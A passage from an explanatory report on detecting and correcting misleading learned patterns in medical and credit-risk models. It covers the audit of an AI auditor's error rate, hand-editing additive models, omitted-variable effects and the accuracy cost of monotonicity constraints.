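*Computation, not weight access* (Liu and Yang, 2026), an earlier study by the same researchers, comes closer to that. They simulated patients with bleeding around the brain and trained a network on records that missed many deaths among women farmers over 65, as if families had taken them home to die. Held-out records would have had the same gap. Astra found the group in all three runs where it could inspect the network's weights and all three where it could only request predictions. It raised one false alarm in six runs on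 a comparison network trained on complete records. A script that tried every simple combination of inputs found nearly the same group in under a second, although its authors again knew what form the answer would take.

### How far to trust the reported problems

In the stroke study, Astra reported many problems besides the planted ones. A program could check 1,089 of its reports against the models, and 655 (60%) failed. To pass, a reported step or subgroup effect had to be at least 0.25 in log-odds and in the stated direction, and an effect reported as reversed had to be reversed on average.

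Most of the failed reports described something that was in the model. In 412 of them, the effect was too small to pass. Nearly all of these were the small steps that tree-based models always contain, with a median size of 0.15. The average risk of death among the later patients was 21.5%. For a patient at that risk, a step of 0.15 raises the risk to about 24%, while a planted step of 1.0 raises it to about 43%. Another 79 reports were true for at least 5% of patients but not on average. The remaining 164, or 15% of all checkable reports, described something that the program could not find in the model.

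Anyone editing a model on this advice should therefore measure each reported effect first, which requires only predictions, not patient outcomes. Otherwise, they may spend effort on trivial steps or "correct" an effect that isn't there. The order of the list helps somewhat, but only if the model has a serious fault. Astra still listed at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs on clean models. The first problem listed passed the check in six of those runs, and the program couldn't find it in 11.

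It is hard to tell from a model's weights that the model is sound. Nusrat and Nusrat gave Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic language model, the weights of radiotherapy networks but no tools. It named the broken rule in 16 of 18 flawed networks but recognized only two of five sound networks as sound without being forced to answer. Running all the networks on test requests and comparing their decisions with the written rules exposed every flaw in under a second. This worked because the rules could be written as a program, which nobody can do for the risk of untreated pneumonia.

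### Whether the patterns hold in later patients

Liu and Yang also asked Astra to list relationships in the eight clean models that were not standard medical knowledge. They tested each one on the patients who joined the trial from April 1995 onward. A relationship held if, after adjusting for the other inputs, it had the stated direction and its 95% confidence interval excluded zero. The table compares Astra's list with random pairs of inputs and with a list from a regression scan, a program that picks the strongest candidates from the training data.

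| Source | Relationships proposed | Held in later patients | Passed a check on the training data | Of those, held in later patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 601 | 68 (11%) | 103 | 34 (33%) |
| Regression scan | 101 | 28 (28%) | 82 | 25 (30%) |
| Random pairs | 348 | 20 (6%) | 17 | 2 (12%) |

The scan's higher rate in the first comparison is partly due to its shorter list. Once both lists had passed the same check on the training data, they did about equally well. Astra's estimates of which relationships would hold were only a weak guide.

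The 11% figure concerns patients and the 60% figure concerns the models. Astra may correctly describe a model that has learned noise. Some of the other 89% may be real but too weak to detect in about 7,600 patients. But a person who finds a medical explanation for each surprise on such a list will mostly be explaining patterns that the later data don't support. Deleting noise is usually harmless, but the editor would be wrong to think it had corrected for past treatment.

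The test separates faithful associations from noise, but harmful associations like the asthma effect can pass it, so passing is not a reason to keep a pattern either.

Agreement between models trained on random resamples of the same data is a weaker check. In the simulated study, Liu and Yang trained three networks this way, and all three showed the same interactions between blood measurements, even though the process that generated the data contained no such interactions. The Explainable Boosting Machine also uses resampling to draw its confidence bands, so a narrow band doesn't guarantee that a pattern will appear in new patients.

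### Treatment effect or real protection?

Once a surprising pattern looks real, someone has to work out whether it reflects good care or something that would protect the patient without that care, such as a milder infection.

If asthma patients survived because they reached a doctor sooner, their advantage should shrink when researchers compare people who waited equally long between first symptoms and treatment. But people who feel worse also tend to seek help sooner, so patients with equal waits may not have been equally ill. The pneumonia inputs came from the first 48 hours in hospital, so some blood tests may have been done after treatment began and been affected by it. Dated records could identify those tests, but they could not show how any of these patients would have done at home.

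Treatment records are a more direct way to find these patterns. Lengerich and colleagues examined three successive databases from the intensive care units of a Boston hospital. In all three, the risk of death rose with the level of sodium in the blood but fell above 150 milliequivalents per liter. In the most recent database, which covers 76,540 hospital stays, staff gave more water and electrolytes to patients above that level. The risk of death associated with creatinine peaked between 3 and 5 milligrams per deciliter, then fell. The use of continuous dialysis, in which a machine does the work of the kidneys, increased sharply at creatinine levels of 3 and 6.

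These matches make a treatment effect more plausible but don't prove it. Patients above a threshold may also be monitored more closely or have different illnesses. For example, some patients with very high creatinine could have long-standing kidney failure that is under control, while some with moderate levels have kidneys that are suddenly failing. The match is also imperfect, since the first increase in dialysis occurs where the risk is highest. The 2022 version of the study linked 8,000 excess American deaths a year to higher mortality among patients with moderate creatinine. The 2025 version omits this estimate and says that proving cause would require prospective studies, which follow patients forward from a planned starting point.

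Data from before a treatment existed could be the best evidence of the untreated risk. If an illness raised the death rate then and lowers it now, treatment is a likely reason. The Boston databases allow a limited version of this comparison. The dip in risk at high creatinine levels became stronger in the newest one, as it would if treatment had improved, while sudden increases in risk at ages 50, 55 and 60 became smoother. But all three databases come from a period with modern intensive care, so none shows the risk without it. Older records also differ in their patients, in other aspects of care and in how illness was recorded, and any of these differences could change a curve.

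Clinicians can often say whether a condition would raise or lower a patient's risk without treatment. They know that failing kidneys are dangerous and that asthma makes breathing harder, and without such knowledge nobody would find the curves surprising. Their expectations can be wrong, and are less helpful when a finding is ambiguous, like the history of chest pain in the pneumonia data. Clinicians also rarely give a number. A doctor may be certain that asthma should not lower a patient's predicted risk without knowing whether that risk should be 10% or 20%.

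## How is an additive model edited by hand?

If a doctor thinks asthma should not lower a patient's predicted risk, someone must express that view as a number before it can affect the model. An additive model stores everything it has learned in tables, so a person can easily overwrite the number for asthma. Choosing the new number is harder, and the old pattern can survive in other parts of the model.

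### A model made of tables

The general formula for an additive model with pairs is

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

For a yes-or-no outcome, E[y] is the predicted probability of that outcome, and the function g converts this probability to log-odds. β₀ is a baseline, the same for everyone, each fⱼ is the shape function of one input, and each fᵢⱼ is the contribution of a pair of inputs, such as age and cancer.

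InterpretML is an open-source package that trains Explainable Boosting Machines. Its documentation page, *Explainable Boosting Machine*, describes each shape function as a lookup table. The software divides each continuous input into bins, such as narrow ranges of age, and adds up small corrections from successive trees to get one value per bin. It then freezes these single-input tables and fits tables for pairs of inputs to the remaining errors.

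To make a prediction, the model looks up one number in each table and adds them to a baseline. Suppose the baseline is −2.20 and a patient's age contributes +0.30, asthma −0.20, temperature +0.50 and one pair of inputs +0.10. The total is −1.50, which corresponds to a risk of 18%.

According to InterpretML's *EBM Internals*, the first entry in each table holds the contribution for a missing value, and it is easy to overlook because the package's graphs do not show it. In the pneumonia model, risk was lower for patients with no recorded level of urea nitrogen, a waste product in the blood, probably because doctors seldom order the test for people who look well. Caruana and colleagues could see this on the graph only because their database recorded a missing test as zero.

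### Why deleting a table barely changes the average

Different sets of tables can produce the same predictions. Adding 5 to every entry in the asthma table and subtracting 5 from the baseline would leave every prediction unchanged, but deleting the asthma table afterwards would leave every patient's log-odds 5 too low. To prevent this, the software centres each table by subtracting its average over the training patients and adding that amount to the baseline. Every table then averages zero over those patients, so removing one doesn't change their average log-odds.

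Suppose 10% of patients have asthma, and asthma lowers the odds of death by 20%, as it did in the pneumonia data. The model's two entries for asthma then differ by log(0.8), or −0.223. Centring sets them at −0.201 for patients with asthma and +0.022 for everyone else. The table shows how deletion changes the predictions for two patients whose other inputs put them at a 10% risk.

| Patient | Log-odds before | Risk before | Log-odds after | Risk after |
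|---|---|---|---|---|
| With asthma | −2.398 | 8.3% | −2.197 | 10.0% |
| Without asthma | −2.175 | 10.2% | −2.197 | 10.0% |

If all patients were like these two, deleting the term would move the average predicted risk only from 10.02% to 10.00%. Caruana and colleagues say that a term can be removed without biasing the predictions. This is nearly true for a weak term like this one, but less true for a strong one, because equal steps in log-odds are not equal steps in probability. If a term raised the log-odds by 1.5 for half the patients and lowered them by 1.5 for the other half, from the same baseline, deleting it would cut the average prediction from 17.8% to 10.0%, and whoever made the edit would have to reset the baseline.

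Deletion also only partly protects asthma patients, because the model then treats asthma as irrelevant. An asthma patient whose other inputs suggest a 2% risk gets a prediction of 2%, and a hospital with a 5% threshold would still send that patient home. Caruana and colleagues also mention redrawing the graph so that asthma raises the predicted risk. In the invented hospital, where the historical risk was 5% and the untreated risk 20%, the asthma entry would have to rise by 1.56, a number that can't be found in any of the model's tables.

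### Changing part of a curve

Often only part of a curve looks wrong. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) describes GAM Changer, a program that displays a model's graphs in a web browser and lets a user select part of a curve and change it. Deletion sets the selected entries to zero, and the other main tools change them in three ways.

Aligning sets every selected bin to the value of the bin at the left or right end of the selection. It is useful when a curve drops at the edge of the data and the editor trusts the neighboring value more than the drop.

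Interpolating replaces the values the model learned between two points with a straight line. If age 81 contributes 0.20 and age 87 contributes 0.50, the ages between them get 0.25, 0.30, 0.35, 0.40 and 0.45.

The third tool makes the curve rise (or fall) throughout the selection while changing it as little as possible. It uses isotonic regression, which finds the rising sequence with the smallest total squared change, weighting each bin by its number of patients. A procedure called pool adjacent violators finds this sequence by going through the bins from left to right. Whenever a value is lower than the one before it, the procedure replaces both with their weighted average. If that average is lower than the value of the bin before it, the procedure pools that bin too.

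Take five invented bins of some measurement that should raise risk as it increases.

| Bin | Patients | Original contribution | After isotonic regression | After raising bin 4 to the level of bin 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | −0.14 | −0.14 | −0.14 |
| 2 | 300 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 100 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 100 | −0.14 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 100 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

Bin 4's value is lower than bin 3's, so the procedure pools the two bins and gives both their weighted average, (100 × 0.16 − 100 × 0.14) / 200 = 0.01. That is lower than bin 2's value, so the procedure pools all three bins, giving (300 × 0.06 + 200 × 0.01) / 500 = 0.04. The values now rise or stay level from each bin to the next, and the table still averages zero.

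With a baseline of −2.197, this edit raises the predicted risk in bin 4 from 8.8% to 10.4% and lowers it in bin 3 from 11.5% to 10.4%. This is a reasonable compromise if the dip in bin 4 is noise. But if the dip appears because doctors treat everyone in bin 4, the original prediction for bin 3 was correct, and the edit makes its patients look safer than they are. The weighting increases this error when the treated group is large. With 1,000 patients in bin 4 instead of 100, the pooled value would be −0.08, and the predicted risk in bin 3 would fall to 9.3%. Isotonic regression stays as close to the data as the rule allows, which is the wrong aim when the data are misleading. Raising bin 4 to bin 3's original value departs further from the data but lowers nobody's predicted risk.

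### Editing the pneumonia model

Wang and colleagues used GAM Changer to edit an additive model of the 14,199 pneumonia patients. The model had an AUC of 0.853. A machine learning researcher made the edits on a video call after discussing each one with a physician and two other researchers. The program measured the edits' effects on 5,000 patients drawn at random from the training data.

They deleted the effect of asthma. Wang and colleagues call this edit conservative because one could argue that asthma should raise the predicted risk. They say it would take further experiments to show whether the model needs more adjustment.

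They also edited the age curve in two places. Predicted risk fell so sharply above age 100 that it matched the risk of people about 30 years younger. The physicians had no good evidence that such old patients really were safer and did not want a model that might deny them care, so the group raised their risk to match that of slightly younger patients. The edit affected 28 of the 5,000 patients. The model now predicted death for two of them who had survived, and accuracy over all 5,000 fell by 0.0004. The program's comparison of the 28 with the rest of the data showed that they were disproportionately women.

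The second change smoothed a sudden rise in risk between the ages of 86 and 87. Wang and colleagues worried that people just below the jump might miss care they needed, so they interpolated the curve from 81 to 87. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues had offered two explanations for a similar jump. Doctors might, perhaps unconsciously, treat patients over 85 differently, or the jump might be an artifact, since the model was less certain at those ages. Smoothing such a jump would remove a real association only if the first explanation were correct.

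Wang and colleagues give the size of the jump as 4.89%, apparently meaning percentage points, but don't say what risk it starts from. A step of 0.2 in log-odds adds five points to a risk of 50% but only two to a risk of 10%, so anyone reporting an edit as a change in probability should say which patient it applies to.

### Editing a sepsis model for children

The other model was trained on a large hospital's records of 26,564 children. It predicted whether a child would receive treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its inputs were seven measurements and 83 keywords, such as "fever" or "fall", from the stated reason for the visit. Its AUC was 0.865. This time a physician made the edits.

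Editing is harder here because the outcome is whether doctors treated a child for sepsis, not whether the child had it. Between 103 and 104°F (39.4 to 40°C), the predicted risk dipped slightly. The group suspected that doctors were waiting to see whether drugs lowered the fever, so sepsis treatment started too late to be counted in the outcome. They flattened the dip because it could lead a doctor to think these children were healthier than they were.

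Two other changes to the temperature curve look more like removing noise. The group interpolated across a peak near 96°F because they knew of no reason for that temperature to be more dangerous than 95°F. They also used isotonic regression to remove several small dips between 104 and 105.5°F. The physician was thinking of a child who might die because their temperature fell in one of those dips and didn't trigger an alert. The physician said, "Taking out unpredictable behaviors from a model to my mind is deeply safer."

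For breathing rate, the model used the difference from the normal rate for the child's age. The predicted risk fell when a child was breathing more than 21 breaths a minute below normal. The group knew of no physiological reason for this, so they flattened the curve there. Between 7 and 40 breaths above normal, they used isotonic regression to keep the curve from falling as the breathing rate increased. They rejected a straight line because it would have erased a plateau between 8 and 28 breaths above normal, most of which isotonic regression preserved. The plateau was informative because many children in that range have asthma or a mild lung infection and don't need treatment for sepsis.

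The blood pressure edits favored false alarms because the physician considered missing a case of sepsis worse. Predicted risk peaked at 15 points below normal and fell at lower readings. Only 19 of 5,000 children had readings more than 20 points below normal, and most of those readings were probably errors. The group still raised the contribution of every reading below −15 to 0.38, its value at the peak. Predicted risk also jumped at readings more than 95 points above normal. These readings were probably errors too, but the group left the jump in place because overestimating risk was the safer mistake.

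The same evidence would therefore justify different edits in a different setting. Wang and colleagues give the example of prostate cancer screening, where false alarms do much more harm, so an editor might prefer to lower doubtful risks. In 2022 they planned to adapt the edited sepsis model for a large hospital and follow its performance over time. Their paper reports no AUC for either edited model and no results from patients.

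### Why the overall score hardly moves

An edit changes overall accuracy by the share of patients it affects multiplied by the change in accuracy among them. Among the 28 patients over 100, the edit lowered accuracy by 2/28, or about seven percentage points. Across all 5,000 patients, it lowered accuracy by 28/5,000 × 2/28 = 0.0004, or 0.04 percentage points.

The same happens with log loss. If the model in the earlier example had been perfectly calibrated, deleting the asthma term would raise the expected log loss by about 0.0016 per asthma patient and by less than 0.0002 on average across all patients. Random variation in a test set of a few thousand patients would hide a change that small.

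GAM Changer therefore also reports scores for the selected part of a curve or for a chosen group, such as women. These scores reveal accidental damage that doesn't show up in the overall score. But they can't be used to judge whether an edit was right, because a good edit that departs from the data and a bad edit would both worsen the affected group's score on the old records. Wang and colleagues treat accuracy on such data as a secondary measure, and argue that a medical edit matters if it changes the prediction for even one patient.

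### Dropping an input lets others take its place

A developer who distrusts the asthma pattern might prefer to remove the asthma column and train the model without it, but other inputs can carry the same information. Removing inputs is common. Of the seven data scientists who tried GAM Changer, one said that after talking to experts they removed inputs whose curves looked wrong, and another had a legal compliance team that decided which inputs to exclude.

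Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have asthma. Of the patients with asthma, 5% died, compared with 10% of the others. Eighty of the patients with asthma and 20 of the others use an inhaler, which itself makes no difference to survival. A model trained on both inputs can learn this correctly, lowering the log-odds of death by 0.75 for asthma and leaving them unchanged for inhaler use.

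Six of the 100 inhaler users died (four with asthma and two without), compared with 89 of the other 900 patients. A model trained without the asthma column therefore learns a gap of −0.54 for the inhaler, nearly three-quarters of the original asthma effect. The table compares this model with one trained on both inputs, whose asthma term is then deleted.

| Group | Patients | Recorded death rate | Predicted risk if asthma is dropped before training | Predicted risk if the asthma term is deleted after training |
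|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma, inhaler | 80 | 5% | 6.0% | 9.3% |
| Asthma, no inhaler | 20 | 5% | 9.9% | 9.3% |
| No asthma, inhaler | 20 | 10% | 6.0% | 9.3% |
| No asthma, no inhaler | 880 | 10% | 9.9% | 9.3% |

Dropping the asthma column leaves most asthma patients with a prediction close to the old one. It also gives a falsely low risk to the 20 inhaler users who don't have asthma. This is omitted variable bias, and it is harder to notice than the original problem because the model no longer has an asthma graph to inspect.

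In the slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana advises developers to keep suspicious inputs in the model during training ("Let model become as biased as it can be") and to delete or edit the terms after seeing what it has learned.

The method works only if the data can separate the two inputs. In the example, the 20 asthma patients without inhalers and the 20 inhaler users without asthma separate them. If every asthma patient used an inhaler and nobody else did, no training method could determine which input mattered, and the editor would have to delete both terms. When the overlap falls between these two cases, training may split the effect between the two tables, so deleting one removes only part of it. The editor can check for this by comparing the remaining contributions for patients with and without asthma, and looking for any input that still lowers the asthma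 patients' predicted risk without a good reason.

The training method affects this division. Chang and colleagues found that a method favoring the strongest inputs could hide the effect of race, while cycling through all the inputs made it visible. According to InterpretML's reference page *ExplainableBoostingRegressor*, which covers the version that predicts quantities, the package has by default combined cycling with "greedy" steps since February 2024. Greedy steps go to whichever input improves the fit most, which can improve accuracy but may change the graphs. Someone training a model to edit it could turn the greedy steps off, or train it both ways and compare the graphs.

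Forcing one curve to rise during training can cause the same problem, because the model may learn the dip through a correlated input instead. InterpretML's *What the FAQ* therefore recommends making a curve monotone after training.

### Pair terms can keep a deleted pattern

Deleting the asthma graph doesn't touch any table that combines asthma with another input. Suppose half of all patients are under 65, asthma is equally common in both age groups, and the model has this pair table:

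| | Under 65 | 65 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma | −0.30 | +0.30 |
| No asthma | +0.03 | −0.03 |

Every row of the table averages to zero, and every column does too, up to rounding, when the column is weighted for the 10% of patients with asthma. The table's effects therefore don't appear in the single-input graphs. If someone deletes the asthma graph, the model still predicts a risk of 7.6% for a younger patient with asthma and otherwise average risk, compared with 10.3% for the same patient without asthma.

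Something similar could happen with the age edits. The pneumonia model of Caruana and colleagues included tables combining age with cancer and age with breathing rate. Leveling the model's age curve above 100 would leave both tables unchanged, so the predictions for some very old patients could still drop. Training the model without these paired tables avoids the problem, and would have lowered its AUC only from 0.858 to 0.854.

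InterpretML's editing functions differ in how they handle pairs:

| Function | What it does | What it leaves unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| remove_terms | Deletes the tables the user names | Any other table that uses the same input |
| remove_features | Deletes an input and every table that uses it | Other inputs that carry the same information |
| scale | Multiplies one table by a constant, so 0 cancels it and 0.5 halves it | The baseline |
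| monotonize | Applies isotonic regression to one input's table | Pair tables |

The package also has functions for copying a model before changing it and for removing tables that no longer have any effect. It has no function for aligning or interpolating, so a user has to overwrite the numbers directly or use GAM Changer. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of interpret*, the developers added monotonize in May 2023 and the other functions that August. NewReleases' *github interpretml/interpret v0.7.7* (2026) lists no changes to them in the March 2026 release.

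These functions make editing very easy. InterpretML's tutorial *Interpretable Classification* trains a model to predict which people earn more than $50,000 a year, then uses one line of code to make the contribution of age rise throughout the age range. Earnings commonly fall after retirement, so this edit may well erase a real pattern, and the tutorial gives no reason for it.

### Clinicians inspect a whole model

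The edits described so far changed a few graphs each. *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission* (Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues, 2022) describes how a team at University Hospital Münster in Germany went through an entire model. The model estimated the risk that a patient leaving intensive care would return or die within three days. The data covered 15,589 stays between 2006 and 2019, and 5.7% of them had that outcome.

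The software first chose the 80 most useful of 1,423 single inputs, then added five pairs of inputs. Two senior physicians and the model's developer reviewed all 85 graphs in four hours, or about three minutes per graph. They looked for four problems they had agreed on beforehand: unfair differences in care, artifacts of data collection, conflict with medical knowledge, and graphs they could not interpret. They found at least one problem in 33 graphs and removed 18 of them. Of those 18, ten were impossible to interpret, six contained artifacts and six contradicted medical knowledge. Some had more than one problem. The reviewers found no unfair differences in care.

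The most useful discovery was that the hospital had changed how it measured blood-clotting time in 2019, so what the model had learned from earlier patients no longer applied. The team removed all five clotting-time graphs because they summarized the same test over different periods, so removing only one would not have been enough.

The table gives the scores on held-out patients from the most recent period. When an outcome is rare, AUC can be high even if most alarms are false, so Hegselmann and colleagues also measured the area under the precision-recall curve. This averages the share of alarms that are correct as the model catches more of the cases. Guessing would score about 0.06 here.

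| Version of the model | Terms | AUC | Precision-recall area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single inputs only | 80 | 0.681 | 0.130 |
| With five pairs added | 85 | 0.646 | 0.113 |
| After the inspection | 67 | 0.680 | 0.119 |

Hegselmann and colleagues say that the inspection improved performance, which is true compared with the model the team inspected. But the five pairs in that model had lowered both scores when the software added them, and the team removed all five because nobody could interpret them. Compared with the 80 single inputs alone, the final model has almost the same AUC and a slightly lower precision-recall area. Both differences are well within the variation between training runs (a standard deviation of about 0.02), so removing 13 single-input terms did not clearly hurt performance. The final model also did about as well as a much less readable one that used all 1,423 inputs and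 had an AUC of 0.665.

This is weak evidence about how much accuracy a model loses when people override true patterns. Most of the graphs the team removed were unreadable or out of date, and removing an out-of-date pattern should make the model more accurate on recent patients. Only six contradicted medical knowledge, and the team didn't measure the effect of removing those six separately. They also didn't test whether the edited model led to better discharge decisions.

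The judgments about which graphs to remove were uncertain. Most graphs had some flaw, so the team removed only those with a clear problem that affected many patients, and kept 15 with known problems. Hegselmann and colleagues expect another team would have chosen differently. The physicians said they found it unnatural to judge one measurement apart from the rest of a patient's condition, and noticed themselves inventing explanations for curves without clear evidence. When a graph was hard to understand, they tended to trust the algorithm more.

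The software's first step, which discarded more than 1,300 inputs before the physicians saw any graphs, may also have hidden some problems. Hegselmann and colleagues acknowledge that some of these inputs may have been needed to reveal a misleading pattern. If an input like asthma had been among them, the physicians might have seen its effect only in an unremarkable curve for another input.

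## How can training be constrained so that the pattern is not learned?

Besides editing a finished model by hand, developers can restrict its training, which works even for models too complicated to edit. They can allow an input to move the prediction in only one direction, penalize the model for relying on an input, or require it to treat two groups alike in some respect.

### One-way rules in boosted trees

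A monotonicity constraint is a rule that the prediction may only rise, or only fall, as a given input rises. Developers often use it with boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees as the Explainable Boosting Machine does, except that each tree can combine several inputs. XGBoost is a popular package for training them. According to its documentation page, XGBoost's *Monotonic Constraints*, an increasing constraint on an input means that for any two values x ≤ x′, with every other input held fixed,

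f(x₁, …, x, …, xₙ) ≤ f(x₁, …, x′, …, xₙ).

The software enforces this as it grows each tree by rejecting any split on the constrained input that would give the higher side a lower value. It also limits the values further down the tree so that later splits can't reverse the order. In LightGBM, another package, the limit was the midpoint between the two sides' values, according to *A better method to enforce monotonic constraints in regression and classification trees* (Auguste, Smirnov and Malory, 2020).

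In an invented example, a single tree sorts 1,000 pneumonia patients into groups and predicts each group's death rate. Boosted trees work the same way, but they predict corrections to the log-odds. The rule is that predicted risk cannot fall as creatinine rises.

1. The tree first splits the patients at a creatinine level of 3. Of the 600 below it, 5% died, and of the 400 above it, 20% died. The order is right, so the split stands. The midpoint is 12.5%, so no group on the lower side may now go above 12.5% and no group on the higher side may go below it.
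2. The tree next tries to split the higher side at a level of 5. Between 3 and 5, 23% died, but above 5 only 11% did, because those patients received dialysis. The software refuses this split, and all 400 patients keep a prediction of 20%.
3. The tree then splits the lower side by whether patients have cancer. Of the 50 who do, 20% died, but the limit cuts their prediction to 12.5%.

| Group | Patients | Recorded death rate | Prediction with the constraint |
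|---|---|---|---|
| Creatinine below 3, no cancer | 550 | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| Creatinine below 3, cancer | 50 | 20% | 12.5% |
| Creatinine 3 to 5 | 300 | 23% | 20% |
| Creatinine above 5 | 100 | 11% | 20% |

The developer wanted only the change in the last row. The patients between 3 and 5 now look slightly safer than they are, a side effect that isotonic regression also had. The cancer patients' prediction fell unnecessarily, since 20% would not have broken the rule. Auguste and colleagues therefore proposed limiting each side by the other side's actual value instead of the midpoint. In their own small example, a group with a true value of 0.7 received 0.45 under the midpoint rule, 0.5 under a faster version of their method and 0.7 under a slower one. In a full model, later trees can correct much of this error. On census data about incomes, their best method reduced the loss by up to 1% early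 in training, but by only about 0.1% at the point where the model performed best.

If every tree satisfies the rule, so does their sum. The guarantee covers every combination of inputs, including patients unlike anyone in the data. It also covers interactions, which InterpretML's monotonize function does not change. But it applies only when comparing patients who are otherwise identical. It doesn't guarantee that people with high creatinine will have higher predictions on average, because they may differ in other ways.

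A constraint can prevent a model from learning an effect in the wrong direction, but it can't supply the correct effect. If asthma is only allowed to raise the predicted risk but is associated with lower risk in the records, the best fit allowed is usually one that ignores asthma. The model would still underestimate the risk that patients with asthma face without treatment, as it would if the asthma term were deleted.

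The rule also removes real patterns as readily as noise. XGBoost's documentation shows this with simulated data in which the true relationship is a rising line with waves. The constrained model captures the overall rise but not the waves.

### Never penalizing a better record

In *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints*, Wang and Gupta (2020) treat these constraints as ethical rules. Deontological ethics judges an action by whether it follows a rule, whereas most research on fair machine learning compares outcomes between groups. They propose two kinds of rules, that a model should not penalize someone for a good attribute and that it should favor the less fortunate when all else is equal.

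Their main example uses records of 27,234 law students to predict who will pass the bar exam from their college grades and their score on the law school admission test. An ordinary neural network sometimes predicted a lower chance of passing for students with better grades. At a test score of 15, its prediction was higher for a grade average of 2.7 than for one of 3.5. An additive model constrained so that raising either input never lowers the prediction was right about 94.97% of held-out students, compared with 94.89% for the same model without constraints.

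Wang and Gupta think some of these reversals come from overfitting where there are few students, in which case removing them does not mean giving up accuracy. They also give the example of a model trained on past reviewers' résumé scores. If those reviewers discriminated against older applicants, the model will learn to penalize long experience. A constraint against this may lower accuracy on held-out résumés, because the same reviewers scored those too.

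Wang and Gupta found little loss of accuracy in their real datasets, with one exception. For 30,000 Taiwanese credit card holders, they required that paying a bill earlier never count against anyone. When the model used all 24 inputs, this requirement lowered its accuracy on people held out of training from 82.02% to 80.86%. Wang and Gupta attribute the drop to chance because accuracy on the training data hardly changed. But an unlucky sample is a weak explanation, since the models with and without the requirement were tested on the same people, and a later study of the same data also found a loss of accuracy.

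The rule protects individuals more than groups. Suppose a college's scoring model never ranks a poorer student below a richer one who spends the same number of hours on extracurricular activities. Richer students may still score higher on average because they spend more hours on them. Wang and Gupta prove that the richer students' average score can be at most C times the poorer students' if scores are never negative and no number of hours is more than C times as common among richer students as among poorer ones.

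### The price of monotonicity

The most systematic measurement of the accuracy lost to constraints comes from lending, where regulators expect banks to be able to explain their models. Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, trained models to predict defaults and bankruptcies on five public datasets with three boosted-tree packages, XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost. For each combination of dataset and package, he trained one model with constraints and one without, using the same data and search for settings.

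Koklev measured AUC and the Brier score. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for default, 0 for no default), so lower is better. If a model gives a borrower a 10% risk of default, the squared difference is 0.81 if they default and 0.01 if they don't. He reports how much the constraints worsen each score as a percentage of the unconstrained model's score, so a 2.4% drop in AUC would take a model from 0.900 to 0.878.

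He estimated the uncertainty with a paired bootstrap, which draws 1,000 random samples from the test cases, with replacement, and scores both models on each. Because both models face the same cases, an unusually easy or hard sample affects both.

The table shows the average loss of accuracy across the three packages, except in the last column, which gives XGBoost's results when Koklev deliberately reversed the direction of every constraint.

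| Dataset | Cases | Inputs constrained | AUC cost | Brier cost | AUC cost, directions reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwanese credit cards | 30,000 | 9 of 23 | 1.1% | 0.7% | 5.6% |
| Polish company bankruptcies | 10,503 | 41 of 64 | 2.4% | 12.9% | about 4% |
| German loans | 1,000 | 4 of 20 | 0.3% | 0.9% | 2.5% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 150,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% | 0.4% | 21.2% |
| Lending Club loans | 1,054,624 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 9.7% |

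Across the 15 pairs of models, the loss in AUC ranged from slightly below zero to 2.9%, and it was never above about 0.2% on the two largest datasets. The 95% confidence interval excluded zero in ten pairs, including all three for the Taiwanese data that Wang and Gupta had used. The bootstrap accounts for chance in the choice of test cases but not in the training data, and Koklev used only one split of each dataset.

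The Polish result shows how much AUC can miss when an outcome is rare. Only 4.7% of the companies went bankrupt, and the area under the precision-recall curve fell by 14% to 16%. Koklev treats the higher Brier score as a loss of calibration. But the score also depends on how well a model separates likely bankruptcies from unlikely ones, and the precision-recall results suggest that the constrained models did this less well. He suspects that he constrained too many inputs for a dataset of this size, but this is a guess based on only one such dataset.

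Reversing the constraints increased XGBoost's average drop in AUC from 0.9% to 8.6%, and its average worsening in Brier score from 3.0% to 11.0%. A mistaken constraint can therefore greatly harm performance, especially on one of the few inputs that carry most of the information. In the Polish data, the reversed constraints reduced performance only 1.6 times as much as the original ones, so the original directions may have fitted many of those inputs poorly too.

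But "mistaken" here means contrary to the data. Koklev chose directions that made economic sense, checked them against the training data and left doubtful inputs unconstrained. Most of his constraints therefore agreed with the overall trend in the records and removed only small irregularities. The small losses of accuracy he found are weak evidence of how much would be lost by overriding a strong pattern that holds in the data. His reversed constraints are a better guide to that. Koklev suggests that a constraint may need reconsidering if it reduces accuracy as much as a reversed one. This is sensible when the records reflect the risk that matters, but a rule that stops the model from treating asthma as lowering the risk of death would arouse the same suspicion, because it also contradicts the records.

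### Which borrowers gain and lose

A small average loss of accuracy can hide larger changes for individuals. *Constrained machine learning models for credit default prediction* (Alonso-Robisco, Carbó and colleagues, 2025) used loans from Lending Club, an American company that matched borrowers with individual lenders, to compare XGBoost models with and without constraints. The constraints pulled predicted risks toward the average, as in the creatinine example, where refusing a split left two groups with the same prediction.

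Borrowers gained when their high predicted risk fell. Many of them later defaulted, and the defaulters' predicted risk fell more than that of borrowers who repaid. The researchers think this explains the constrained model's lower accuracy. *Rethinking AI in Credit Decision-Making*, by two of the researchers, de Haro Rodríguez and Alonso, describes the losers as borrowers whose low predicted risk rose, often younger people with higher incomes. The accuracy loss appeared only in the second decimal place, and both models relied on largely the same inputs.

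The researchers conclude that the constraints would not, in principle, harm people's access to credit. That is plausible for a safe borrower whose predicted risk rises slightly but stays below the lender's cutoff. That borrower could still pay more if the lender bases interest rates on predicted risk. The study also has the selective labels problem because it covers only people who received a loan.

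### Penalizing a model for its reasons

A direction makes sense for an input like creatinine but not for a patch of an image. For such inputs, developers can add a penalty to the loss that training tries to minimize. *Controlling Implicit Shortcut Reliance in L2 Spoken English Auto-markers* (2026), which concerns the automatic marking of spoken English, gives a simple form:

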